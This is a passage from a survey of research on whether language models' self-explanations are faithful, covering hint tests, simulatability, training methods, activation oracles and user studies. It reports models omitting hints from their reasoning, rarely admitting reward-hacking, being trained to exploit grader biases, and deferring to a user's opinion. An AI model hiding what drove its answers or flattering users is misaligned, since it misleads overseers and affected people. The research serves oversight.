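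In the edit test, researchers insert a word into the question. If the answer changes and the explanation doesn't mention the word, they count the explanation as unfaithful. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Jordan, who stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. Asked why, a model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. When the word "secretly" is inserted before "stayed late", the model answers that Jordan wanted to take the credit. A faithful explanation of the second answer would mention the secrecy.

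This test comes from Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, who trained a program to find suitable words. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023), the program exposed an unfaithful explanation for up to 46% of the questions in a dataset, and up to 59% when the researchers also tried random words. These figures count every question for which the search found at least one failure, so they overstate how often an ordinary explanation fails. The new word might also shift the model's focus to another part of the sentence, which would then be the real reason for the change.

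The third test alters the reasoning text itself. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes, reworded it, or replaced it with dots. For example, a researcher changes "1 × 2 × 3 = 6" to "1 × 2 × 3 = 8" and asks for the final answer. If the model still answers 6, its answer didn't depend on that step. Models relied on their reasoning much more in some tasks than in others, and larger models tended to rely on it less than smaller ones. The researchers reworded the reasoning to check whether the choice of words carried hidden messages, and found no sign that such messages contributed much to the models' accuracy.

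But a model that can work out 3! without help is right to ignore the mistake. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that reasoning improved accuracy only slightly on the tasks in that study, so the models may have been answering directly from the question.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* notes that an answer may depend on the reasoning text even though the text omits something in the prompt that influenced the answer. In that case, the model would pass the alteration test but fail the hint test.

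### How often reasoning models mention a hint

In 2025, Chen and colleagues gave reasoning models multiple-choice questions with six types of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned this in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

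Young repeated the experiment with 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each type of hint, which always pointed to a wrong option. A hint counted as influential only if the model switched to that option, which happened 10,276 times. Young then classified the reasoning text from these cases in two ways, once with Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge and once with a keyword search that passed unclear cases to a panel of three language models.

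| What the hint claimed | Hint acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 | Hint acknowledged, keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata gives this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

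The two methods disagree most about the professor hint, probably because they count different things. A keyword search accepts any text that reports what the professor believes, even if the model then writes that it will work the problem out independently and arrives at the professor's answer anyway. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning presented the hint as something the answer depended on.

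DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with the Claude judge, almost twice its score in 2025. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Percentages from different hint studies therefore can't be compared directly. Comparisons within a study are safer, and in this one the models ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Model size explained very little of this variation. For example, two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

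Models mentioned hints that involved breaking rules more often than hints that involved social pressure. Young also cites a more extreme result from Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. This result may encourage someone who relies on reasoning text to catch misconduct, but it should not encourage someone who wants to know why the model gave an ordinary answer.

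By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the information. A more mundane explanation is that the prompt asked them to select exactly one answer, and a reply of little more than a letter has no room for reasons. Either way, a person who sees only the answer usually doesn't learn about the hint.

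Even the full reasoning text may mislead readers about when the model settled on its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a study of models' internal activity in which they settled on an answer early and then kept writing reasoning.

### Unfaithful, or just incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test confuses incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning. A neural network combines too many influences at once for a few sentences to list, so reasoning that omits the hint may still describe other influences correctly.

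In one study of three small language models, the hint test labelled at least 80% of the reasoning texts unfaithful. Replacing those texts with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so some of the "unfaithful" reasoning did affect the answer. The study also found that part of a hint's effect on the answer can pass through reasoning that never mentions the hint.

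Their other experiment gave each model several attempts. If a model mentions the hint with probability *p* each time, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts mentions it is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With the professor hint, this chance rose to almost 90% after 16 attempts for Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. It stayed below 50% for the other two models, and it hardly rose for hints in metadata or formatting. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise as a sign that the explanations are incomplete, since more attempts would not help a model that never discloses the hint.

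The formula overstates how often a reader would see the hint mentioned. A model that mentions the hint in only one text out of ten would score about 81% after 16 attempts, but someone who reads a single text would have a 90% chance of seeing no mention of it.

Whether an omission matters depends on what the explanation is for. In the loan experiment with religious affiliation, the models' remarks about debt may well have influenced their decisions. But an explanation that mentioned only debt would still have misled a rejected applicant who suspected discrimination.

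### Can a reader predict the next answer?

Hint tests also become less useful as models improve, because researchers have nothing to measure when a model ignores the hints. In 2025, Anthropic wrote of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the company did "not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, quote that admission and propose a test based on ordinary cases. It measures simulatability, which is how well someone who has read an explanation can predict the model's answers to other questions. For a medical question, it works like this:

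1. A language model reads a description of a patient, predicts whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its prediction.
2. The researchers pick a second patient from the same dataset who differs from the first in at most two features, such as age and type of chest pain.
3. Another language model, the predictor, sees the first case and the answer to it. It guesses what the first model will answer for the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it.
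4. The first model answers the second question, which shows whether each guess was right.

The test covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It used five predictors and 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas.

The simulatability gain is the predictors' accuracy with explanations minus their accuracy without them. A predictor that is already right 90% of the time can gain at most ten points, so the researchers divide the gain by the largest gain possible. The result is the normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

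NSG = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For Gemma 3 4B, the predictors were right 70.37% of the time without explanations and 81.19% with them:

NSG = (0.8119 − 0.7037) / (1 − 0.7037) = 0.1082 / 0.2963 ≈ 0.365

The explanations removed a little over a third of the predictors' errors. An NSG of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative value would mean the explanations made the predictions worse.

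Explanations helped for all 18 models. The plain gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and the normalised gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. Larger models did better in some families but not in others:

| Model family | NSG, smallest version | NSG, largest version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 11.0% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 | 17.5% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5 | 32.8% | 34.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 | 30.8% | 28.4% |

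Gemma 3 4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored highest. Mayne and colleagues conclude that very weak models explain themselves poorly, but that size matters little once a model is modestly capable. Letting a model reason for longer also made little difference.

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whether or not it reflects how the model decided. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. NSG fell in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. For the GPT-5 models, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. The models' own explanations therefore contain something that other models' explanations lack. But the drop is small, so most of the benefit comes from reasons that another capable model could have supplied without information about how the first one worked.

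Some of the benefit comes from correcting a bias in the predictors. Without an explanation, they predicted too often that the answer would change. Stronger predictors did this less and gained only about five points from explanations, compared with 11 or 12 for weaker ones.

For the Qwen models, the researchers compared explanations written for the user with the reasoning text. The explanations were better for prediction, although they averaged 135 words and the reasoning averaged 722. One possible reason is that the prompt asked for the important factors in the explanation but not in the reasoning.

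Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and cited "the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. Explanations of moral dilemmas had the lowest average NSG, 6%, and those by Gemma 3 12B made predictions markedly worse, with an NSG of −30%.

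The choice between a self-explanation and an extracted one also depends on how much computing each needs. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) studied language models that decide whether two database records describe the same thing. Their self-explanations were fluent and took little computing but were only weakly faithful, and the features a model named as important often didn't match the changes it said would reverse its answer. Post-hoc methods were much more reliable but needed far more computing. The paper's own system, Ellmer, uses the self-explanation to guide a post-hoc method's search, which preserved the quality of the explanations with less computing.

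### Training on the model's own behaviour

Networks trained on datasets such as e-SNLI learned to give the reasons people would give. Several recent projects instead take the training signal from what the model itself does.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, started with single words. They blanked out each word of a text in turn and measured how far the model's confidence in its answer fell:

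influence of a word = confidence with the word − confidence without it

When a language model labels "I hate waking up early" as "negative", the word that most influenced its answer might be "hate". Researchers trained two versions of the language model Tulu-2 to explain an answer by naming the most influential word, blanking it out, or replacing it so that the answer would change. The tasks were judging the mood of social-media posts, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting news by topic. An explanation passed the test if editing the text as it indicated changed the model's answer.

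On the social-media posts, the larger model's pass rate rose from 14% to 26% for naming the word, from 11% to 20% for blanking it out, and from 30% to 60% for replacing it. The 26% and 20% rates are probably not far from the maximum, because removing even the most influential word changed the answer only about 30% of the time.

A model trained to name important words in social-media posts also improved on the other two tasks, by seven and four percentage points. Training on the other two kinds of explanation did not reliably help with new tasks. But within a single task, training on one kind of explanation often improved the others, which suggests that the models learned more than a fixed response.

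In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) turn the prediction test into a training method for reasoning text. They add a cue to a question, such as the user's opinion, and run the model with and without it. A second model reads the reasoning and predicts the answer the first would have given without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence. When the rewrite leads to a correct prediction, training makes it more likely and the original less likely.

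This training method makes a model's deference to the user visible but does not remove it. In one question, a woman who had eaten the last donut, which her husband was saving for breakfast, asked whether this was morally unacceptable. The prompt added that the user thought the answer was no. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B reasoned that taking the donut was a minor matter and answered no. After training, it still answered no, but wrote that the act was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer yes, adding, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

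On pairs of sentences like those in e-SNLI, the share of cue-driven answers that the second model detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Detection also improved with new cues and on other datasets, but the improvement was much smaller for cues against an option, such as a note marking it as incorrect. On ordinary related questions with no cue, a separate round of training improved prediction by only about two points. Neither kind of training helped with the other kind of question.

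In July 2026, Cheah and colleagues published a study that used reinforcement learning on explanations written after the answer. They rewarded models for mentioning an inserted word or opinion if and only if the insertion changed the answer. They used equal numbers of insertions that did and didn't change the answer, so a model gains nothing by mentioning all of them or none. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on e-SNLI and on questions about social situations, and kept two other datasets for testing.

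Each model's score was the correlation between what changed its answer and what its explanation mentioned, where 1 would be perfect. For inserted words, the score rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. The paper also reports large gains for inserted opinions and on the two held-out datasets. But it gives the same scores for inserted opinions under two different training methods, so the exact figures are doubtful.

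The other method trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. They learned to do this fairly well, but their explanations still didn't mention the influences they could now detect. Detecting an influence and disclosing it seem to be separate skills, at least in models of this size.

Learning from inserted words carried over only slightly to inserted opinions in Llama (0.18) and not in Qwen. Cheah and colleagues also acknowledge a flaw in the training. Before it began, they recorded which insertions changed each model's answers, but those answers can shift during training. Part of the gain may therefore have come from the answers changing to match the earlier records.

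### Consistency or inner process?

All these tests compare one output with another. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that the tests therefore measure self-consistency, which is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't establish it. A network could use one set of parameters to answer questions and a separate set to write reasons that fit the answers. It would pass every test even though its reasons played no part in its answers.

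"On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations" applies several existing tests to the same 11 models and five tasks. The results differ widely, which suggests that the tests don't all measure the same property. The paper also introduces CC-SHAP, which calculates how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two sets of numbers. This measure comes a little closer to the model's inner process, but the paper describes it too as a measure of consistency.

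Herrewijnen and colleagues go further in a July 2026 opinion paper. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that a language model has no access to the process that produced its answer, and that the usual tests depend on three assumptions that language models violate:

- **The same model and input give the same result.** Language models can give different answers and different explanations each time.
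- **Similar inputs lead to similar decisions for similar reasons.** Removing a comma can change a model's answer.
- **Some words matter more than others, and each contributes separately.** A model may ignore the text and answer from general knowledge, for example by still reporting a mood after someone has deleted every emotional word.

In the prediction experiments, models' own explanations were consistently a little more useful for prediction than those of equally capable outsiders, which suggests that models have at least some access to how they decide. This held even for the Gemma models, which had no reasoning text to consult. Mayne and colleagues also checked how much of the error randomness could explain. For Qwen3 32B, a perfect predictor would have reached an NSG of 78%, while the explanations achieved 36%, so inconsistent answers explain only a minority of the shortfall. Rewording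 the prompt for the same model moved its score by less than four points.

Mayne and colleagues also define faithfulness differently. They call an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs, so testing outputs is appropriate. This definition suits a bank that wants to know how its software will treat the next applicant, but it suits an investigator less well, because a model might behave predictably on ordinary cases and conceal its reasons when it has something to gain. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether results from harmless settings apply to such cases.

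The objection is also stronger when an explanation passes a test than when it fails one. If an explanation cites only debt, but changing the applicant's religion repeatedly reverses the decision, researchers can tell without looking at the model's parameters that the explanation left out something that mattered. To confirm that an explanation is right, they would also need evidence from inside the model.

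Herrewijnen and colleagues propose treating self-explanations as arguments to weigh and judging them by whether they help people make good decisions. For example, a model could list the evidence for and against several diagnoses, and a doctor could check each point against the patient's records before choosing one. This doesn't help a refused loan applicant, who needs to know what the decision was actually based on. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon."

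## Can explanations be drawn from a model's internal states?

Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word in a text. The model uses these intermediate results to work out the next word. Some researchers now produce explanations from the activations instead of asking the model for its reasons or comparing its outputs. If this works, it could provide evidence from inside the model, which tests on outputs can't.

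### Two accounts of 36 + 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, compared a model's explanation of how it did a sum with a trace of its activations. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. Asked how it got that, it said it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), "carried the 1", and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). This is the method schools teach, and every step is correct.

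The researchers then traced how the model had arrived at 95. A single neuron in a language model often does several unrelated jobs, so they trained a more readable substitute for part of the network. The substitute has 30 million "features", which are rarely active and often correspond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. An attribution graph shows which features were active for one prompt and how they affected each other and the answer. The graph for this sum has two paths:

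- **A rough estimate.** Features for adding something near 57 fed into one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. That fed into a feature for a sum near 92.
- **The last digit.** A feature for a number ending in 9 fed into one for adding such a number. Next came a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and then one for a sum ending in 5.

The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The model's reply was partly right because the second path does look up 6 + 9, but neither path carries a 1.

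A trace like this is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers test it by changing features and watching the output. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active when the model predicted the publication year in a citation of the journal *Polymer*. Adding the volume number, 36, to the year before the journal's founding, 1959, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed to 1998.

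Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training data, much as networks trained on e-SNLI imitated the reasons people wrote. This imitation did not require the explanation to match the method the model had learned for adding.

The case shows that such a mismatch can happen, but not how often. The researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only a small part of what the model did.

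An attribution graph resembles the record of concepts and their causal relations that Baaj and colleagues wanted in 2019. The program extracts the relations from the model, but people have to name the concepts. Lindsey and colleagues named features by reading texts in which they were active, but nobody could do this for all 30 million features.

### Naming the parts of a network

Researchers therefore have language models write the names. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, credit this approach to work from 2022 and 2023, including a paper by Bills and colleagues called *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. In outline, it works like this:

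1. Run the model on many texts and record how active the component is on each word.
2. Have a language model write possible descriptions of the words that activate it. If those are "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", one description might be "city names".
3. Give each description to a second language model, the simulator, which predicts how active the component will be on each word of a text.
4. Score the description by comparing the predictions with the real activity, and keep the best one.

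The score for a description *E* is a correlation, where 1 would be perfect:

score(*E*) = average over texts of corr(real activity, activity predicted from *E*)

A high score can mislead because it depends on the texts used in the test. If the only cities in those texts were Tokyo and Paris, "capital cities" would score as well as "city names". The feature that helped add 36 and 59 is a harder case because it was also active on astronomical measurements, a table of costs and academic citations, where the connection to addition is far from obvious. Someone who tested it only on citations might call it "publication years ending in 5" and get a high score without discovering its role in addition.

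The score also measures only what activates a component, not what the component does. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 pushed it towards answering 9 but also passed the 9 on to the multiplication. A description of the inputs that activate those features would cover neither effect.

Li and colleagues trained language models to write a description directly from a feature's list of numbers, without seeing any texts. They used features of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and compared several explainers. All figures are out of 100:

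| Explainer | Similarity to reference descriptions | Score on features | Score on whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, trained | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Copying the description of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained, best of five settings | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 |
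| The reference descriptions themselves | 100 | 43.3 | – |

The table gives another reason to distrust the score. The untrained model's descriptions scored higher than the copied ones, even though they were much less similar to the reference descriptions. The best trained explainers also outscored the reference descriptions, which Li and colleagues attribute to errors in the references.

Li and colleagues conclude that models have "privileged access" to their own workings, because Llama-3.1-8B explained itself better than a different or larger model did. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier release, explained it about as well, so having similar activations seems to matter more than being the same model. The 70-billion-parameter model got its results only after the researchers trained a conversion between its activations and the smaller model's. Without that conversion, it scored 12.6 on whole activations.

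Another of their experiments comes closer to explaining causes. Given "Paris is the capital of", a model predicts "France". If researchers replace some of its activations for "Paris" with those for "Rome", the prediction may change to "Italy", depending on which layers they alter. A copy of Qwen3-8B trained on such cases predicted the exact result for the original model 64% of the time, compared with 54% for a trained Llama-3.1-8B and 5% for Qwen3-8B without training. In a similar test, the trained copy was right 83% of the time about how removing a hint would affect the original's answer. Li and colleagues still recommend checking these explanations with direct experiments when the stakes are high.

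### Asking questions about activations

An auditor usually has a question in mind, such as whether a model is hiding something, and a list of named features may not answer it. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer ordinary questions about activations. The oracle's prompt contains a question and some placeholders, and the software adds an activation from the model under study at each placeholder:

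*h′* = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖

Here *h* is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, and *v* is the activation from the model under study. The formula scales *v* to the same length as *h* so that neither dominates the other.

The oracles learned from about a million examples in which they answered questions about a model's instructions, answered yes-or-no questions about a text, or predicted the words just before or after the activations they received.

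In one test, the researchers used 20 models that others had trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles' answers are often wrong and rarely indicate uncertainty.

An oracle can also give a right answer for the wrong reason. It may reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer from that (text inversion), or it may rely on prior knowledge. Researchers have tried several ways to rule out both possibilities.

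One way to test whether an oracle draws on a model's activations is to ask about facts that appear in neither the text nor the oracle's training. Karvonen and colleagues taught models invented facts about 100 fictional people, then gave each model a prompt containing only a name. Oracles trained on the original models, which had never seen these facts, had to identify details such as the person's favourite food. Oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained oracles. For Claude Haiku 3.5, the figure was 35%. Some of the information must have come from the activations, but the oracles missed most of it, while the open models themselves answered over 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly.

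A simpler check is to run the oracle without activations. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, did this with questions about topics that Chinese models had learned to lie about. The oracle's answers were at least as good as those it gave with activations, so it had probably already learned the facts.

They also kept the words the same and changed the model's situation. For example, some models received a complete puzzle about a swimming pool, and others received one with the dimensions missing. The researchers inserted identical phrases into both solutions, gave the oracle the activations for those phrases, and asked whether the model lacked information. The oracle gave the same answer in 53 of 54 pairs.

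The oracles did no better on arithmetic. They kept answering "10" or "12" when asked what number a model was about to give, even when the true answer was 138 or −8,369. The right number may have been among the oracles' next guesses, but the researchers didn't test this rigorously.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that some of these tests were unfair. Oracles built on Qwen models tend to answer "no" to everything, so their accuracy looks like chance even when they give "yes" a higher score in the right cases. In a test of whether a model was deferring to its user, an oracle's accuracy was 50%, but its AUC was 0.83. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher "yes" score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) This doesn't fully answer the criticism, because Jakkli and colleagues also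 reported AUC for their own test of deference, and the highest was only 0.60.

Bauer and colleagues also changed the oracle's training. A language model split another model's reasoning in two and wrote questions about the second part that were hard to answer from the text of the first. The oracle had to answer them using activations from the first part. This and other changes raised its score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance.

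The new oracles still often gave made-up answers. One remedy is to ask several times and keep only answers that recur. On the secret-word test, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When at least eight of ten answers had to agree, 94.3% of the remaining answers were right, but only 19.4% of cases produced an answer.

### Turning the text back into an activation

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, and usually nobody knows what an activation contains. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoided this with a pair of language models. The first writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If *h* is the original and *ĥ* the rebuilt version, training reduces the error ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². The researchers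 report the result as a share of the variation between activations:

variance explained = 1 − (average error / average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A value of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 is perfect. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The two models could have developed a private code that let them rebuild activations well but meant nothing to people. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes made the rebuilt activations only slightly worse, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

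They also edited descriptions to test whether the model's behaviour would change. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme for "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching edits, such as "carrots" to "cheese". They converted the original and edited descriptions into activations and added the difference to the model's own. This steered the poem towards the new rhyme about half the time.

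In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a calculation tool for a problem whose answer was 491, but researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. Unlike in the 36 + 59 example, an attribution graph supported the explanation in words, since features for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92".

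Many details in the descriptions are false. For instance, a description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text didn't mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred at several nearby words were more reliable. These checks cover only claims about the text, because nobody can directly check what a model was "thinking" in the same way.

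Prior knowledge is a problem here too. In one test, AI agents had to find out why a model behaved oddly. The model had been trained on fake documents describing biases in the systems used to grade AI answers, then trained further to exploit those biases. Agents with access to the descriptions could identify this cause without seeing the training data, and some descriptions named a fake study from the documents. But the model that wrote the descriptions had started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its information about the study may have come from its own training rather than from the activations. Such descriptions are still useful to an auditor looking for hidden motives, but they are weak evidence about what led to a particular answer.

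### Should an explanation describe the mechanism?

Lindsey and colleagues judged the model's reply about 36 + 59 by whether it described the computation, and concluded that the model could add the numbers but lacked insight into how it did so. In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) rejects that standard for explanations in general, though he doesn't discuss this case. According to Choi, someone who asks "why did you say that?" usually wants reasons that, if true, would make sense of the answer. People don't answer by reporting the activity of their neurons, which they can't observe, and a language model can't observe its activations any better. On this account, a justification is correct if it is consistent with the facts about the subject.

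By that standard, the model gave a good explanation. A child who doubts that the answer is 95 can check it by working through the carrying on paper. "It's near 92 and ends in 5" would be less convincing, because the child would first have to trust the estimate.

But the researchers had asked *how* the model got the answer, and it said it had taken a step that it hadn't. Besides giving reasons or reporting neurons, an explanation can describe the method in everyday terms. For example, "I estimated about 92 and knew it had to end in 5" would have been roughly true. Choi's comparison with people overlooks this kind of answer. Someone who carries a 1 on paper can report it accurately without knowing anything about the brain, although people also invent such accounts, as Clancey suspected doctors did when they explained their own rules.

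The method matters most when the answer is wrong. A person who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85 instead of 95, while a model that estimates the sum poorly but gets the last digit right could answer 85 or 105. A developer who believed the explanation about carrying would look for the wrong fault.

Reasons are enough to settle whether 95 is correct because arithmetic has a standard that doesn't depend on who did the sum or how. Lending has no such standard for borderline cases. In the experiment with applicants' religion, the same debts were a reason for refusal in one response and were outweighed in another. Both justifications were consistent with ordinary lending practice, so both could pass Choi's test, but the applicant needs to know what made the difference. Choi's wider argument applies only to subjects where someone can specify what counts as correct.

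For the sum, the model could have satisfied both sides by presenting carrying as a way to check the answer, without claiming to have used it.

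## Do textual explanations help the people who receive them?

People usually like explanations in words, and in some studies words have helped them make better decisions. In experiments with language models, however, explanations also made people more likely to accept wrong answers. Studies often merge four outcomes that need separate measurements. Suppose a bank clerk reviews the refusals that a model recommends:

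| Outcome | What it means for the clerk | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | The clerk finds the explanation clear and satisfying | Ratings |
| Understanding | The clerk can tell what the model would do with a shorter loan | Questions with known answers |
| Deciding better | More of the clerk's decisions turn out well | Results of the decisions |
| Appropriate reliance | The clerk follows the model when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong | Agreement with right and wrong recommendations, counted separately |

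Good decisions don't prove that people are relying on a model appropriately. If a model is right 95% of the time, a clerk who accepts every recommendation without reading it will also be right 95% of the time, but will never catch a mistake.

Liking an explanation also doesn't mean that a person understands it. In the experiment where 231 people predicted an AI agent's actions, participants did better with a decision tree but preferred the text. Because the two can differ, Bove (2023) measured objective understanding and satisfaction separately in a doctoral thesis on explanation displays. Showing several counterfactual examples made the explanations easier to understand, while helping people compare the examples seemed promising mainly for improving satisfaction.

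### Selling ice cream in uncertain weather

In one of the larger comparisons of words with graphics, Gkatzia, Lemon and Rieser (*Natural Language Generation enhances human decision-making with uncertain information*, 2016) recruited 442 people through social media to play a game. Each player used four weeks of rain and temperature forecasts for two places to choose where to send an ice-cream seller, then stated how confident they were. A confident player made money if the weather stayed dry and lost money if it rained.

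Some players saw only graphs of the forecasts and their probabilities, some saw only text, and some saw both. The researchers used SimpleNLG to write the text in two styles. For sunny intervals with a 30% chance of rain, the style based on international guidelines read "Sunny intervals with rain being possible - less likely than not". The other style imitated television forecasters and read "Mainly dry with sunny spells", without mentioning rain.

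| What players saw | Average winnings, everyone | Confidence, everyone | Average winnings, women | Confidence, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs only | 81.15 | 78.5% | 60.83 | 74.6% |
| Text only | 101.33 | 66.0% | 113.86 | 65.8% |
| Graphs and text | 117.51 | 83.7% | 118.41 | 81.3% |

Players who saw both text and graphs won about 45% more than players who saw only graphs. Players who saw only text won about 25% more than the graph-only group, although they were the least confident of the three groups in their choices.

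The game rewarded players both for choosing well and for knowing how sure to be, so the winnings reflect a mix of the two skills. Text may have helped partly by making players more cautious, since a hesitant player loses less when it rains. The researchers found no significant difference between the two styles of text, though this doesn't show that leaving out the rain was harmless.

Men did about equally well with every format, so women account for most of the overall gain. Gkatzia and colleagues relate this to research in which women did better on verbal tasks than on visual ones. One game isn't enough evidence for a lender to choose a format by sex, but the lender could give everyone both a chart and a text. The results support putting uncertain numbers into words, but they can't show whether text helps people understand why an AI system made a decision, because the game only tested forecasts.

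### Leaves and pasta

In *An Exploratory Study on the Benefits of using Natural Language*, Alonso, Ramos-Soto and colleagues (2017) studied a system that uses fuzzy rules to identify leaves. They used a web survey to test the hypothesis that people find the system's decision easier to understand when they also get a description in words of how the rules led to it. The results supported the hypothesis.

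An expert wrote the descriptions by hand, following an established method for designing text generators. The survey therefore shows what good text can do, but a program might not write as well.

Two years later, Baaj and Poli (2019), in *Natural Language Generation of Explanations of Fuzzy Inference Decisions*, had a program write the text and designed a protocol for evaluating it. Their example was a fuzzy system that classifies pasta. For each rule that applied, the program identified which part determined how strongly it applied. The evaluation found that the explanations made the reasoning transparent, were consistent and worked well overall, "despite limitations".

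A developer can't learn what to fix from an overall verdict like this. In their other 2019 paper, Baaj and colleagues suggested that evaluators could assess an explanation's content without regard to the text. An invented rule for the pasta system can illustrate what separate scores would reveal. Suppose the system identifies a pasta as rigatoni if it is short and ridged. In many fuzzy systems, a rule like this applies only as strongly as its weaker condition. If the pasta is short to degree 0.9 and ridged to degree 0.4, the rule applies to degree 0.4 because of the ridges.

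A program that explains how it classified a piece of pasta could get either the content or the wording wrong. It might write "This is probably rigatoni because it is short", which is easy to read but names the wrong condition. Or it might write "Rule 4 activation 0.4, limiting term ridged", which is correct but which few cooks would understand. Readers would probably rate the first explanation higher. An evaluator who compared both with the rule would see that the first is wrong and the second only needs rewording.

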